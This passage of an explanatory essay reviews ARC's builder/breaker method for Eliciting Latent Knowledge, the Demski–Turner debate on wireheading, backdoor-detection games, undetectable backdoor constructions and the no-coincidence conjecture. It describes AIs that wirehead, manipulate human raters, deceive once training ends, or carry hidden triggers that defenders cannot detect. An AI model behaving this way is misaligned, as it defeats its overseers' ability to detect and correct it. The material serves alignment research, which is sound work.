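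Finally, many small risks can add up. Shlegeris doesn't think terrorists are very likely to infiltrate the group that labels an AI's training data, but he guesses that there are a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. If each had a one in a thousand chance, and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10 percent. He also mentions that people tend to be too optimistic about plans, which is a reason to adjust all estimates but doesn't favour any particular story.

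| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to someone who calls the story far-fetched | Fit with the ELK work |
|---|---|---|
| Something is searching for the failure | The search will find it, however rare it is | Fits the AI's search for plans, but not the training of the reporter |
| Most available models are bad | The failure is common, and we should argue about how common | Weak, since Christiano and colleagues don't claim that most reporters are bad |
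| A general solution should assume little | It may be rare, but a solution to it should cover the other cases | Strongest |
| Work does most good in bad scenarios | It is unlikely, but effort counts for more there | Partial, since they hope to help in worlds where AI progress is fast |
| Small risks add up | It probably won't happen, but we should prevent it anyway | Weak, since the breaker needs only one story |

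In the ELK story, the vault's AI searches for plans whose footage people will like, so it will find a perfect fake if one exists and scores well enough. The reporter comes from a different search, gradient descent, which doesn't favour deception for its own sake. Anyone deciding whether to use the baseline strategy would therefore want to know how often training produces a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues give no estimate because they are looking for a strategy that works whatever gradient descent finds.

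Their reason is therefore closest to the cryptographer's, but the analogy is imperfect. Removing the eavesdropper can never make an encrypted message less private, whereas a strategy that works on a predictor that uses a Bayes net could still fail on a messier, real one. So the breaker has to keep adding cases, and even a long list of toy cases may not cover the real one.

Shlegeris's reply on behalf of the cryptographer is also conditional. He would keep working under a pessimistic assumption because nobody has yet convinced him that it makes the problem impossible. A cryptographer who found that privacy was impossible on a tapped line would try to keep the line from being tapped. Similarly, if every conceivable strategy fails in some strange world, researchers have reason to ask how to avoid that world.

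Mary Phuong, who gave Shlegeris suggestions on the post, proposed reducing his reasons to two questions: when we should believe that things will go badly, and when we should focus our efforts on worlds where they do. A counterexample in the ELK game bears mostly on the second question, and readers who take it as a forecast will think ARC is more pessimistic about gradient descent than it is.

### Dropping a method or studying it

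Abram Demski discusses a common case of this misreading in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. Reinforcement learning trains an AI by rewarding some of its actions, and an AI wireheads if it takes control of its reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. Someone who reads a lot of alignment research might conclude that researchers are confident that AIs trained this way will wirehead. Demski thinks these readers mistake a breaker's objections for predictions. If a builder proposed a plan that relied on the AI wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't.

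The breaker argues that rewards cannot rule out wireheading, because an AI that pursues the intended goal can earn the same rewards in training as one that understands the feedback process and aims for good feedback. Builders have suggested letting people score hypothetical situations too, so that they can give a low score to one in which the AI tampers with its feedback. Demski replies that the AI might then manipulate the people doing the scoring. He considers the human simulator another example of the same failure.

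Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, made the strongest objection to this way of arguing in a comment on Demski's post. He thinks builders and breakers keep assuming speculative dangers until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and have lost touch with the real problem.

Turner's example also involves a diamond. Developers train a network to predict data and imitate people, then reward it for approaching a diamond but not other objects. Turner conjectures that the network will know about training in general at this stage but won't be modelling its own training in detail. The rewards strengthen the parts of the network that led to the rewarded action. If those parts represent diamonds, the network will soon earn most of the available reward by pursuing diamonds. There will then be little gradient left to build up a part that pursues the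 reward itself.

Turner admits that this argument may fail, but he objects that, in his experience, people then conclude that basic reinforcement learning obviously won't work and start designing complicated schemes to stop the AI from modelling its feedback. He would prefer them to ask which training settings lead an AI to model its feedback and which don't. They could study this with existing networks by finding the concepts a network uses to make decisions, then training it further with reward and observing which of those concepts grow stronger.

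He also distinguishes between choosing a method to use and choosing one to study. If developers had to launch an AI tomorrow, they should add up the current probabilities of failure. But if experiments could greatly reduce the uncertainty about a simple method, a researcher has reason to run them before turning to other methods. Someone can make this objection and still grant that the breaker's story is plausible, so it is harder to answer than a complaint that the story is far-fetched.

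Demski sees the game as cooperative, although the ELK report describes it in terms of winning and losing. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. The breaker tries to keep them from accepting a bad plan, and the builder tries to keep them from rejecting a good one. A helpful breaker looks for the objection that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, that is a good sign for the plan.

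A builder can also claim that a plan will probably work, rather than that it will work even in the worst case. The breaker then has to show that failure is too probable for that claim. In Demski's example, a builder assumes that at least one of several tossed coins will land heads, and the breaker points out that they could all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if a catastrophe would follow. With a billion coins, the builder can ignore that possibility. But if one improbable story suggests many others like it, the players should consider their combined probability.

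Demski's example of a good plan is a quantilizer, an AI that does not look for the best possible action. It considers the actions that some trusted source, such as a person, might take, ranks them, and picks at random from the top few percent. If one in a million of the person's actions would be catastrophic and the AI picks from the top 1 percent, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in ten thousand:

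0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

The builder can prove this without defining "catastrophe", as long as the source is that safe. A breaker can still tell a plausible story in which the AI picks a catastrophic action. That story would refute a claim that the plan always works, but this builder has claimed only that such an action is unlikely.

A builder can also protect a plan by having more than one argument for it. Suppose there are three assumptions, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being true. A safety argument that needs two of them holds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the builder has three arguments, each using a different pair of assumptions, at least one argument holds whenever no more than one assumption fails. The chance of that is:

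0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Demski calls the number of assumptions that can fail without the plan failing its safety margin. Here the margin is one. He warns that people could inflate it by counting weak arguments. But a plan with a margin of one survives any story that breaks a single assumption, however likely or unlikely the story is.

Demski replied to Turner that when the breaker raises wireheading, the builder can make exactly the argument about diamonds. If an assumption can be tested by experiment, the builder's next move can be to run that experiment. Demski compared the game to a search in which each counterexample lowers the estimated value of one region, and players should go back to earlier regions when they get stuck. He suspected that Turner was describing players who tend to treat counterexamples as decisive and never go back. Turner agreed that he was criticising the game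 as he remembered people playing it. He sketched a dialogue in which the builder defends reinforcement learning and the breaker asks about the details of the algorithm, and he thought such an exchange would be productive.

Demski still trusts experiments less than Turner does. He thinks AI safety needs an unusually well-argued plan, because it is easy to imagine a failure so extreme that humanity gets only one attempt. He also doubts that observations of today's networks will carry over to much more capable ones. He compares relying on them to examining this side of a hill to learn about the landscape beyond it.

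Their remaining disagreement is about how training works. Demski suspects that a large enough network already contains, by chance, a part that models the training process, as well as the part that developers want, so the gradients have to favour the wanted part. Turner expects them to, because training first strengthens simple features, such as detectors for the edges of objects, and these influence what the network learns later. He says the AI might eventually model its training and deceive people, but not right away.

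He adds that an AI that picked up both goals could still be fine, because it can value more than one thing. Demski replies that this depends on how the AI combines them. If it is 51 percent confident in one goal and 49 percent confident in the other, and maximises expected value, it may give up the second entirely for a small gain on the first. An AI that bargained between the goals would compromise, but Demski doesn't see why ordinary training would produce one.

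Turner also says that the breaker's argument proves too much, because it would make every loss function unsafe. One can say of any loss function, even a perfect one, that some part of the network might model the training process, aim for a low loss, and grow stronger as a result. One reply accepted this as perhaps the cleanest explanation of why alignment is so hard by default, but Turner thinks the argument is bogus. Demski would consider the worry about deceptive AIs basically solved if someone found a measure of simplicity and had good reason to think it would filter out models of the training process. The obvious measures don't seem to work. For instance, the shortest program that fits a great deal of data from our universe may well model our universe, including the training. He knows of no one who has made the argument successfully, but he doesn't think the direction is obviously wrong.

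Christiano's rule is harder on Turner than Demski's version of the game. Under that rule a story is plausible until someone shows otherwise, and Turner offers only a conjecture that the network will learn the right concept, so basic reinforcement learning loses. This verdict is reasonable if it means that nobody has shown reinforcement learning to be safe regardless of how networks turn out. It doesn't follow that people should stop studying reinforcement learning, and Turner is right to object when they do. An unlikely story should be enough to keep a proposal from counting as a complete solution. It should also prompt experiments on the conditions under which the story would come true.

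### Whether players find out when they are wrong

Letting stories rule out proposals makes sense only if people can judge the stories well enough. Christiano and colleagues say their method plays a role similar to that of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. Many machine learning researchers had told them that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback, and Christiano and colleagues share many of these concerns. They think robust progress is very difficult without something like proof or experiment, and they expect many questions in alignment theory to turn out to be subtly misposed.

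But they believe the game gives strong enough feedback to make real progress. They say that because they work only with ideas they think they could make precise, they very rarely end up in a confusing argument about whether a counterexample "really defeats a strategy", and that they learn something when an idea turns out not to be precise. They also think the work stays close to the problem they care about, because they can trace every counterexample to ELK back to a situation in which a powerful AI deliberately and irreversibly disempowers humanity.

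The philosopher Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt this in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, which sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, researchers can check whether a number, such as a model's score on a test, has gone up. In sciences like biology and physics, they have to interpret results, but they can run further experiments and often check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it, and they never get to see the answer. His examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate, where disagreements last much longer than in the sciences.

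He includes in this last group the work of developing and criticizing alignment methods that nobody can test yet. One of his examples is Christiano's early work on iterated amplification, a way of training AIs on tasks that people break into smaller ones. He notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good. He thinks these fields have made progress and that human judgement provides some signal in them, but he considers that judgement risky to rely on.

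The ELK game is part mathematics and part futurism. Anyone can check that a computer cannot simulate its own atoms, or that a translator that keeps growing will eventually be larger than a human simulator of fixed size. In these cases, the players are working out what follows from stated assumptions, and they can find their mistakes much as a mathematician can. But no one can check in this way whether science takes far more computation than gradient descent, or whether an advanced AI would think in concepts that people don't share. The players can surprise each other, but they can't be surprised by an experimental result, because the AI they are discussing doesn't exist.

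Letting unlikely stories count makes it easier for the players to agree on whether a strategy has failed, although Christiano and colleagues don't put it this way. If the players had to agree on how probable each story was, every round would depend on a forecast about future AI, and people have a poor record of evaluating such forecasts. Under ARC's rule, the players have to agree only that the story is consistent and that the strategy fails in it. This is easier to check, but a strategy that fails might still be good enough in practice. The verdicts from Demski's probabilistic version matter more in practice, but the players are less likely to agree on them.

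Under ARC's rule, people still have to judge whether a model really knew an answer, and this would become a problem if a strategy failed only in doubtful cases.

The prize contest is weak evidence that the game leads different people to similar ideas. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. But the contestants had all read the same report, with the same counterexamples, and ARC judged all the entries, so the convergence is little evidence of whether independent breakers would give the same verdicts.

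Carlsmith thinks empirical work can help with this problem. As AI systems improve, people can test claims that used to be purely theoretical, and some claims about deceptive AIs have already become testable. He calls research conceptual when people have to decide whether to rely on it before any test is available. Some of the breaker's claims may therefore become testable in time, and others may not.

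He also suggests using experiments to improve how people evaluate research, including conceptual research. For the ELK game, researchers could write proposals with known flaws, mix them with others, and count how many of the flaws each breaker found. They could also include proposals that provably work in some small formal world, to see how often breakers reject a good one. The results would help show how far to trust a breaker who finds nothing wrong. But the researchers could plant only flaws they already understood, and breakers might be much worse at finding other flaws.

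## Replacing told stories with formal conjectures

A formal definition could replace some of the judgement that breakers must now supply. Christiano feels there is "some precise problem here that we are groping towards", and much of ARC's work since the ELK report has been an attempt to state it.

### How cryptographers replaced their stories

Christiano's precedent for replacing stories with formal conjectures is cryptography, which also relied on informal stories about attackers in its early days. For example, suppose anyone can encrypt a message, and the same message always encrypts the same way. An eavesdropper who knows that the secret is either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words and see which one matches. The designer can fix this by mixing random numbers into the message, but then someone may tell a story in which the eavesdropper learns only the message's last digit.

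In the early 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition that covers all of these stories. Semantic security requires that anything an eavesdropper can efficiently work out about a message from its encrypted form, they could also have worked out without seeing it. An equivalent version is a game in which the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them picked at random, and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time satisfies:

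|P(the guess is right) − 1/2| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is the length of the key, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n as the key gets longer. The eavesdropper who encrypts both words wins every time, so the original scheme fails. A proof that a new scheme meets the definition usually assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, but it covers every such attacker, including those nobody has imagined.

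The definition doesn't cover an attacker who can trick the recipient into decrypting other messages, so cryptographers told that story too and wrote a stronger definition. Christiano notes that cryptographers still sometimes go back to informal stories when they need a new notion of security. He also thinks alignment may not have spent unusually long at the stage of informal stories, since very few people work on it the way he does.

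### Explaining why the footage looks normal

ARC's first restatement of the vault problem was mechanistic anomaly detection, introduced in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers would look for an explanation of why the predictor expects to see a diamond in ordinary cases. When the AI proposes a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If the plan would fake the image, the predictor still expects a diamond on the screen, but for a different reason, so the developers would reject the plan. Nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, which was the hard part of training an honest reporter. The explanation could be a mathematical object that no person can read.

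*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested a simple form of this idea. It trained detectors on a model's internal features to flag inputs that differed a lot from those in the training environment, and tried many kinds of feature and scoring rule. The detectors worked well on only some tasks. They were also built to flag unusual inputs, whereas ARC wanted to detect when the usual explanation no longer applies.

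### A game with a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. An AI that behaves well only in training is like a model whose trigger is a sign that training is over. In their game, an attacker takes the breaker's place and a defender takes the builder's:

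1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and a function f from an agreed class F. Each function answers 0 or 1, and f plays the part of the cooperative model.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger, each with a 50 percent chance, and has to tell which. They see a complete description of the function.

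The backdoored function has to satisfy two conditions:

P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

f* must give the wrong answer on the trigger, but it can disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of the inputs drawn from D. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

These rules play the role that the word "plausible" played in the ELK game. They exclude a model that misbehaves often, because ordinary testing would catch it, and a model too complicated to belong to F. They also exclude an attacker who picks the trigger, or even sees it before choosing f. To see why, suppose that every function in F outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. An attacker who knew the trigger x* could choose an f that outputs 1 on x*, and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whichever function the defender received, it would output 1 on one random input and would come with an unrelated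 random input, so the defender could only guess which function it was.

With the rules as they are, a defender with unlimited computing power can do well. Their best chance of winning is:

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Θ hides a constant factor. The defender labels new random inputs with the function they received, learns another function from those labels, and checks whether both functions give the same answer on the suspicious input. They repeat this many times and decide by majority.

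For example, suppose that VC(F) is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender can use 200,000 labelled inputs each time, with at most a 20 percent chance that f and f* disagree on at least one of them. The best learning method then mispredicts f's answer on a new input at most 0.5 percent of the time, and with enough repetitions the defender wins about 98.5 percent of games. If ε were one in a thousand, the defender could use only 200 inputs each time, and the argument would guarantee nothing.

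Christiano and colleagues don't find this kind of defence satisfying for alignment, because they worry that a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. They prefer a mechanistic defence, which examines how the function arrives at its answer. Their example is a class of decision trees, which ask yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input until they reach a leaf that contains the answer. The defender just counts how many questions the tree asks before it answers.

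Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and f and f* can disagree on at most a 2⁻⁶⁰ fraction of them. If the trigger reaches a leaf after *a* questions in f and after *b* questions in f*, at least a 2^−(*a*+*b*) fraction of inputs reach the same two leaves, and the functions disagree on all of those inputs. So *a* + *b* is at least 60, and one of the two leaves is at least 30 questions deep. In f, a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability at most 1,000 / 2³⁰, or about one in a million. A deep leaf is therefore good evidence that the defender has received f*, and the defender can use this test without learning anything.

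They know few other examples. A similar trick for logical formulas would look for a gate (a single logical step) whose inputs would be very unlikely if the formula's input were random. But Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Full worst-case analysis would allow a much stronger attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves loans. The company wants to sell customers a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

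"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two ways a company training a model could hide a backdoor in it. The first works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model can't feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original. The second works on certain simple types of network. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers. Even someone with the finished weights, the training data and the random numbers can't efficiently detect the tampering, as long as certain mathematical problems are hard.

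Goldwasser co-defined semantic security, and the reasons for wanting a definition are similar for backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues say that without formal definitions and proofs, research on backdoors can become a cat-and-mouse game in which rival groups keep announcing better attacks and better detectors. They define undetectability, like semantic security, through a game in which a player tries to tell two things apart.

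Because of this result, the defender in the 2024 game only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, rather than find a backdoor by inspecting the model. But this is also impossible if F is rich enough. Christiano and colleagues prove it for polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of logical operations that don't grow too fast as the input gets longer. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, a program that rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from.

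The attacker's f is an obfuscated circuit whose answers look random, and f* is an obfuscated copy with the answer for x* flipped. They disagree on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, but one with polynomial time can't do noticeably better than guessing at random.

This construction is a hard case of the kind Christiano had counted as a victory in 2021, and it is precise enough for anyone to check the proof. But it is a hard case for alignment only if training could produce something like it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also acknowledge that their analogy is flawed, because the attacker's method in the game has to work for a random trigger, whereas a deceptive AI's behaviour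 would come from its architecture and training data, and nothing would make its trigger random. So even a class of models that is easy to defend in the game could contain a deceptive model that the defence would miss.

Even with a definition, people can therefore still disagree about plausibility, but they will be disagreeing about whether the rules resemble training. Everyone can at least agree on what follows from the rules.

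### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs explanations for what neural networks do, so it matters whether such explanations always exist. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's question of why mathematicians believe some unproved statements. For example, most believe that every digit appears equally often in π, because if 3 were slightly more common there would have to be a reason, and there is no sign of one. Gowers's informal principle is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. One example in the paper is that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, although their only proof depends on strong forms of the unproved Riemann hypothesis.

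ARC's formal version is about reversible circuits, which turn each input into a different output and so could run backwards. Take a circuit C whose inputs and outputs have 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and if the outputs were random, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending the same way. The chance that none of them does is then roughly:

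(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, we should expect about 1,024 such inputs, and the chance of finding none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. So if a circuit does have property P, there should be a reason. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program V, which receives a circuit and an advice string π, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, there is some reasonably short π that makes V accept;
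- for at least 99 percent of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice string is the explanation. Without the condition on random circuits, V could accept every circuit. V can be wrong about 1 percent of random circuits because ARC is asking only for an argument that makes the coincidence unsurprising, not for a proof.

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every V that rejects 99 percent of random circuits also misses some circuit with property P, whatever advice it receives. Doing this by constructing a circuit is hard. Someone could obfuscate a circuit that obviously has the property, but then π could contain the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices, and V could rerun the obfuscation. A method for constructing a counterexample tends to contain the explanation V needs. Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher, has pointed out that someone could refute the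 conjecture without such a method, by proving that every V misses some circuit without identifying the circuit. He also reports that in ARC's experiments, small reversible circuits generated in a way another person had suggested had the property because of very obvious structure. This is only weak evidence for the conjecture, because larger circuits have more room to hide their structure.

Refuting this conjecture wouldn't require anyone to judge plausibility, as a failure story does. But the conjecture is only that an explanation exists, and ARC's plan also depends on being able to find it with reasonable effort.

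### Every network or only trained ones

The result about obfuscated circuits would probably rule out ARC's methods if they had to work on every possible network, given only the finished weights. ARC can avoid this problem by arguing that trained networks are special or by using more information than the weights.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes an argument of the first kind. Kaneko considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training data. If training on those labels teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form that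 each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the text, both the attacker and the defender succeeded. When he chose the key so that recovering the rule was a standard hard problem in cryptography, neither did better than chance. The argument does not cover the planted backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which enter through the random numbers or the weights.

However, this argument assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko treats getting them as a separate question, but that is most of the difficulty with a deceptive AI, since developers may have no examples of it misbehaving. Such an AI may also use signs that nobody has labelled to decide whether it is in training.

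The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies on the additional information instead. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who had the attacker's key could easily spot the trigger in their obfuscated circuit. Developers are in a similar position, because they have the whole training process and the data. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one member's account of the agenda, focuses on using this information. He thinks that analysing a model's weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had deliberately obfuscated them. ARC therefore plans to build an explanation of the model during training, recording each new piece of structure as it is added. ARC hopes that the explanation will then include every fact the model learns, even those no human knows.

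### A former member's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote three posts on why he doubts that ARC's research agenda will work. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommended the posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. Matolcsi puts the chance that the full agenda succeeds at about zero, and says his colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20 percent.

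Matolcsi finds the no-coincidence principle dubious, though somewhat plausible. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the Hadamard conjecture, which is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason for it to be true and couldn't find one, so they are more or less committed to thinking that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason. Matolcsi calls this an awkward belief to base an alignment agenda on.

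He worries more about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because those words appeared together in its training data, and an explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But if the explanation can also include, as a brute fact, that the model behaves well whenever people test it, it is useless for catching deception. Someone therefore has to decide which brute facts to allow. If none are allowed and the model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, the explanation-finder might use its whole budget rediscovering gravity, which the model itself never learned.

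In 2026, Christiano replied that ARC had clearer answers than the year before. ARC now aims to explain everything about a system that is purely computation, such as a chess program playing against a known opponent, and to accept brute facts only about data from the outside world. It would prefer the simplest facts. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would adopt it as a fact about the world. This answer is reasonable in outline, but ARC has not tested it, and Christiano says it can't until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Another ARC researcher had hoped to put off the problem but later conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid it.

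Matolcsi also asked what happens if an AI company isn't training its models from scratch. ARC's method has to observe training from the beginning, so it couldn't be used if the company only wanted to keep adjusting a base model from 2024. As he understood it, ARC accepted that this could be fatal to its approach and thought it might have to ask the company to train a new model.

He had volunteered to write up ARC's plans while he worked there, but put it off because he could never describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. In 2021, Shah had the same trouble describing how Christiano judged failure stories. Formal statements such as the no-coincidence conjecture are easier to pass on, but the reasons for thinking they matter to alignment were still hard to learn from the people who held them.

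### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now aims to outperform random sampling at predicting what neural networks do, a more specific goal that is easier to test. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the organisation made its fastest progress in years in 2025, after adopting this goal.

Sampling, which means running a model on many inputs and counting the outcomes, is a poor way to look for rare disasters. If a model would do something catastrophic on one in a billion inputs, a million tests have only about a 0.1 percent chance of showing it. ARC wants estimators that work from the weights instead. According to its matching sampling principle, for any type of network and any degree of precision, some such estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC already has an estimator that beats sampling at predicting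 the average output of a standard type of simple network with random weights.

ARC calls these estimators mechanistic, though the member who wrote the 2026 account admits that nobody there has a clear definition of the word. The usual explanation is that a mechanistic method never assumes that the cases it hasn't seen resemble the cases it has. His example is estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, sampling puts the average for all the numbers at 40 / 1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the scores are balanced and unrelated to each other, so it adjusts only for the numbers it has checked and gives 40 / 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This estimate could be badly wrong if the scores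 had some hidden pattern, but ARC claims that someone could then describe the pattern as advice and correct the estimator.

For a trained network, the advice would come from the structure that ARC records during training. Developers would use the improved estimator to predict how often the model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model to make that estimate small. ARC has made much less progress on this part. The ARC member says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag". Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part that comes most directly from the vault, is mostly on hold. He can't say how it would work, and nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture.

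Christiano expects an estimator to answer questions such as how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. In a comment under *Returning to ARC*, he acknowledges that this wouldn't catch an AI that took over in a way no investigation could reveal. To catch one, developers would need to refer to the causes of what they observe, and ARC has not yet worked out how.

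### The forecasts of 2021

| Forecast in 2021 | Chance | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano finds a strategy with no plausible failure story | 25 to 50 percent | He hasn't found one |
| A worst-case solution to ELK exists | About 50 percent | Nobody has found one or shown that it is impossible |
| Major progress on ELK within a year | 25 percent | The contest produced new ideas and no solution |

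Whether the third forecast came true depends on what counts as major progress. After the contest, ARC turned to explaining networks, which suggests that it didn't think it was close to solving ELK directly. A failure would be weak evidence about Christiano's judgement anyway, since he had given failure a 75 percent chance. Compared with a sceptic who had given it a 95 percent chance, a failure would favour the sceptic by only 0.95 / 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1.

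Christiano has become less optimistic about what he is working on. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. This figure isn't directly comparable to the first forecast, because the new goal has a deadline and requires methods that run efficiently on real models. He splits the goal into two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. ARC can't yet find explanations that efficiently even for the simplest networks it studies.

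He still holds ARC to the standard he set in 2021. He thinks most other alignment research depends on finding training settings that happen to produce well-behaved models, whereas he wants ARC's methods to work even if every competitive way of training produces models that game their training. But he now expects to learn sooner if he is wrong, because ARC's bet is specific and falsifiable. If the bet fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
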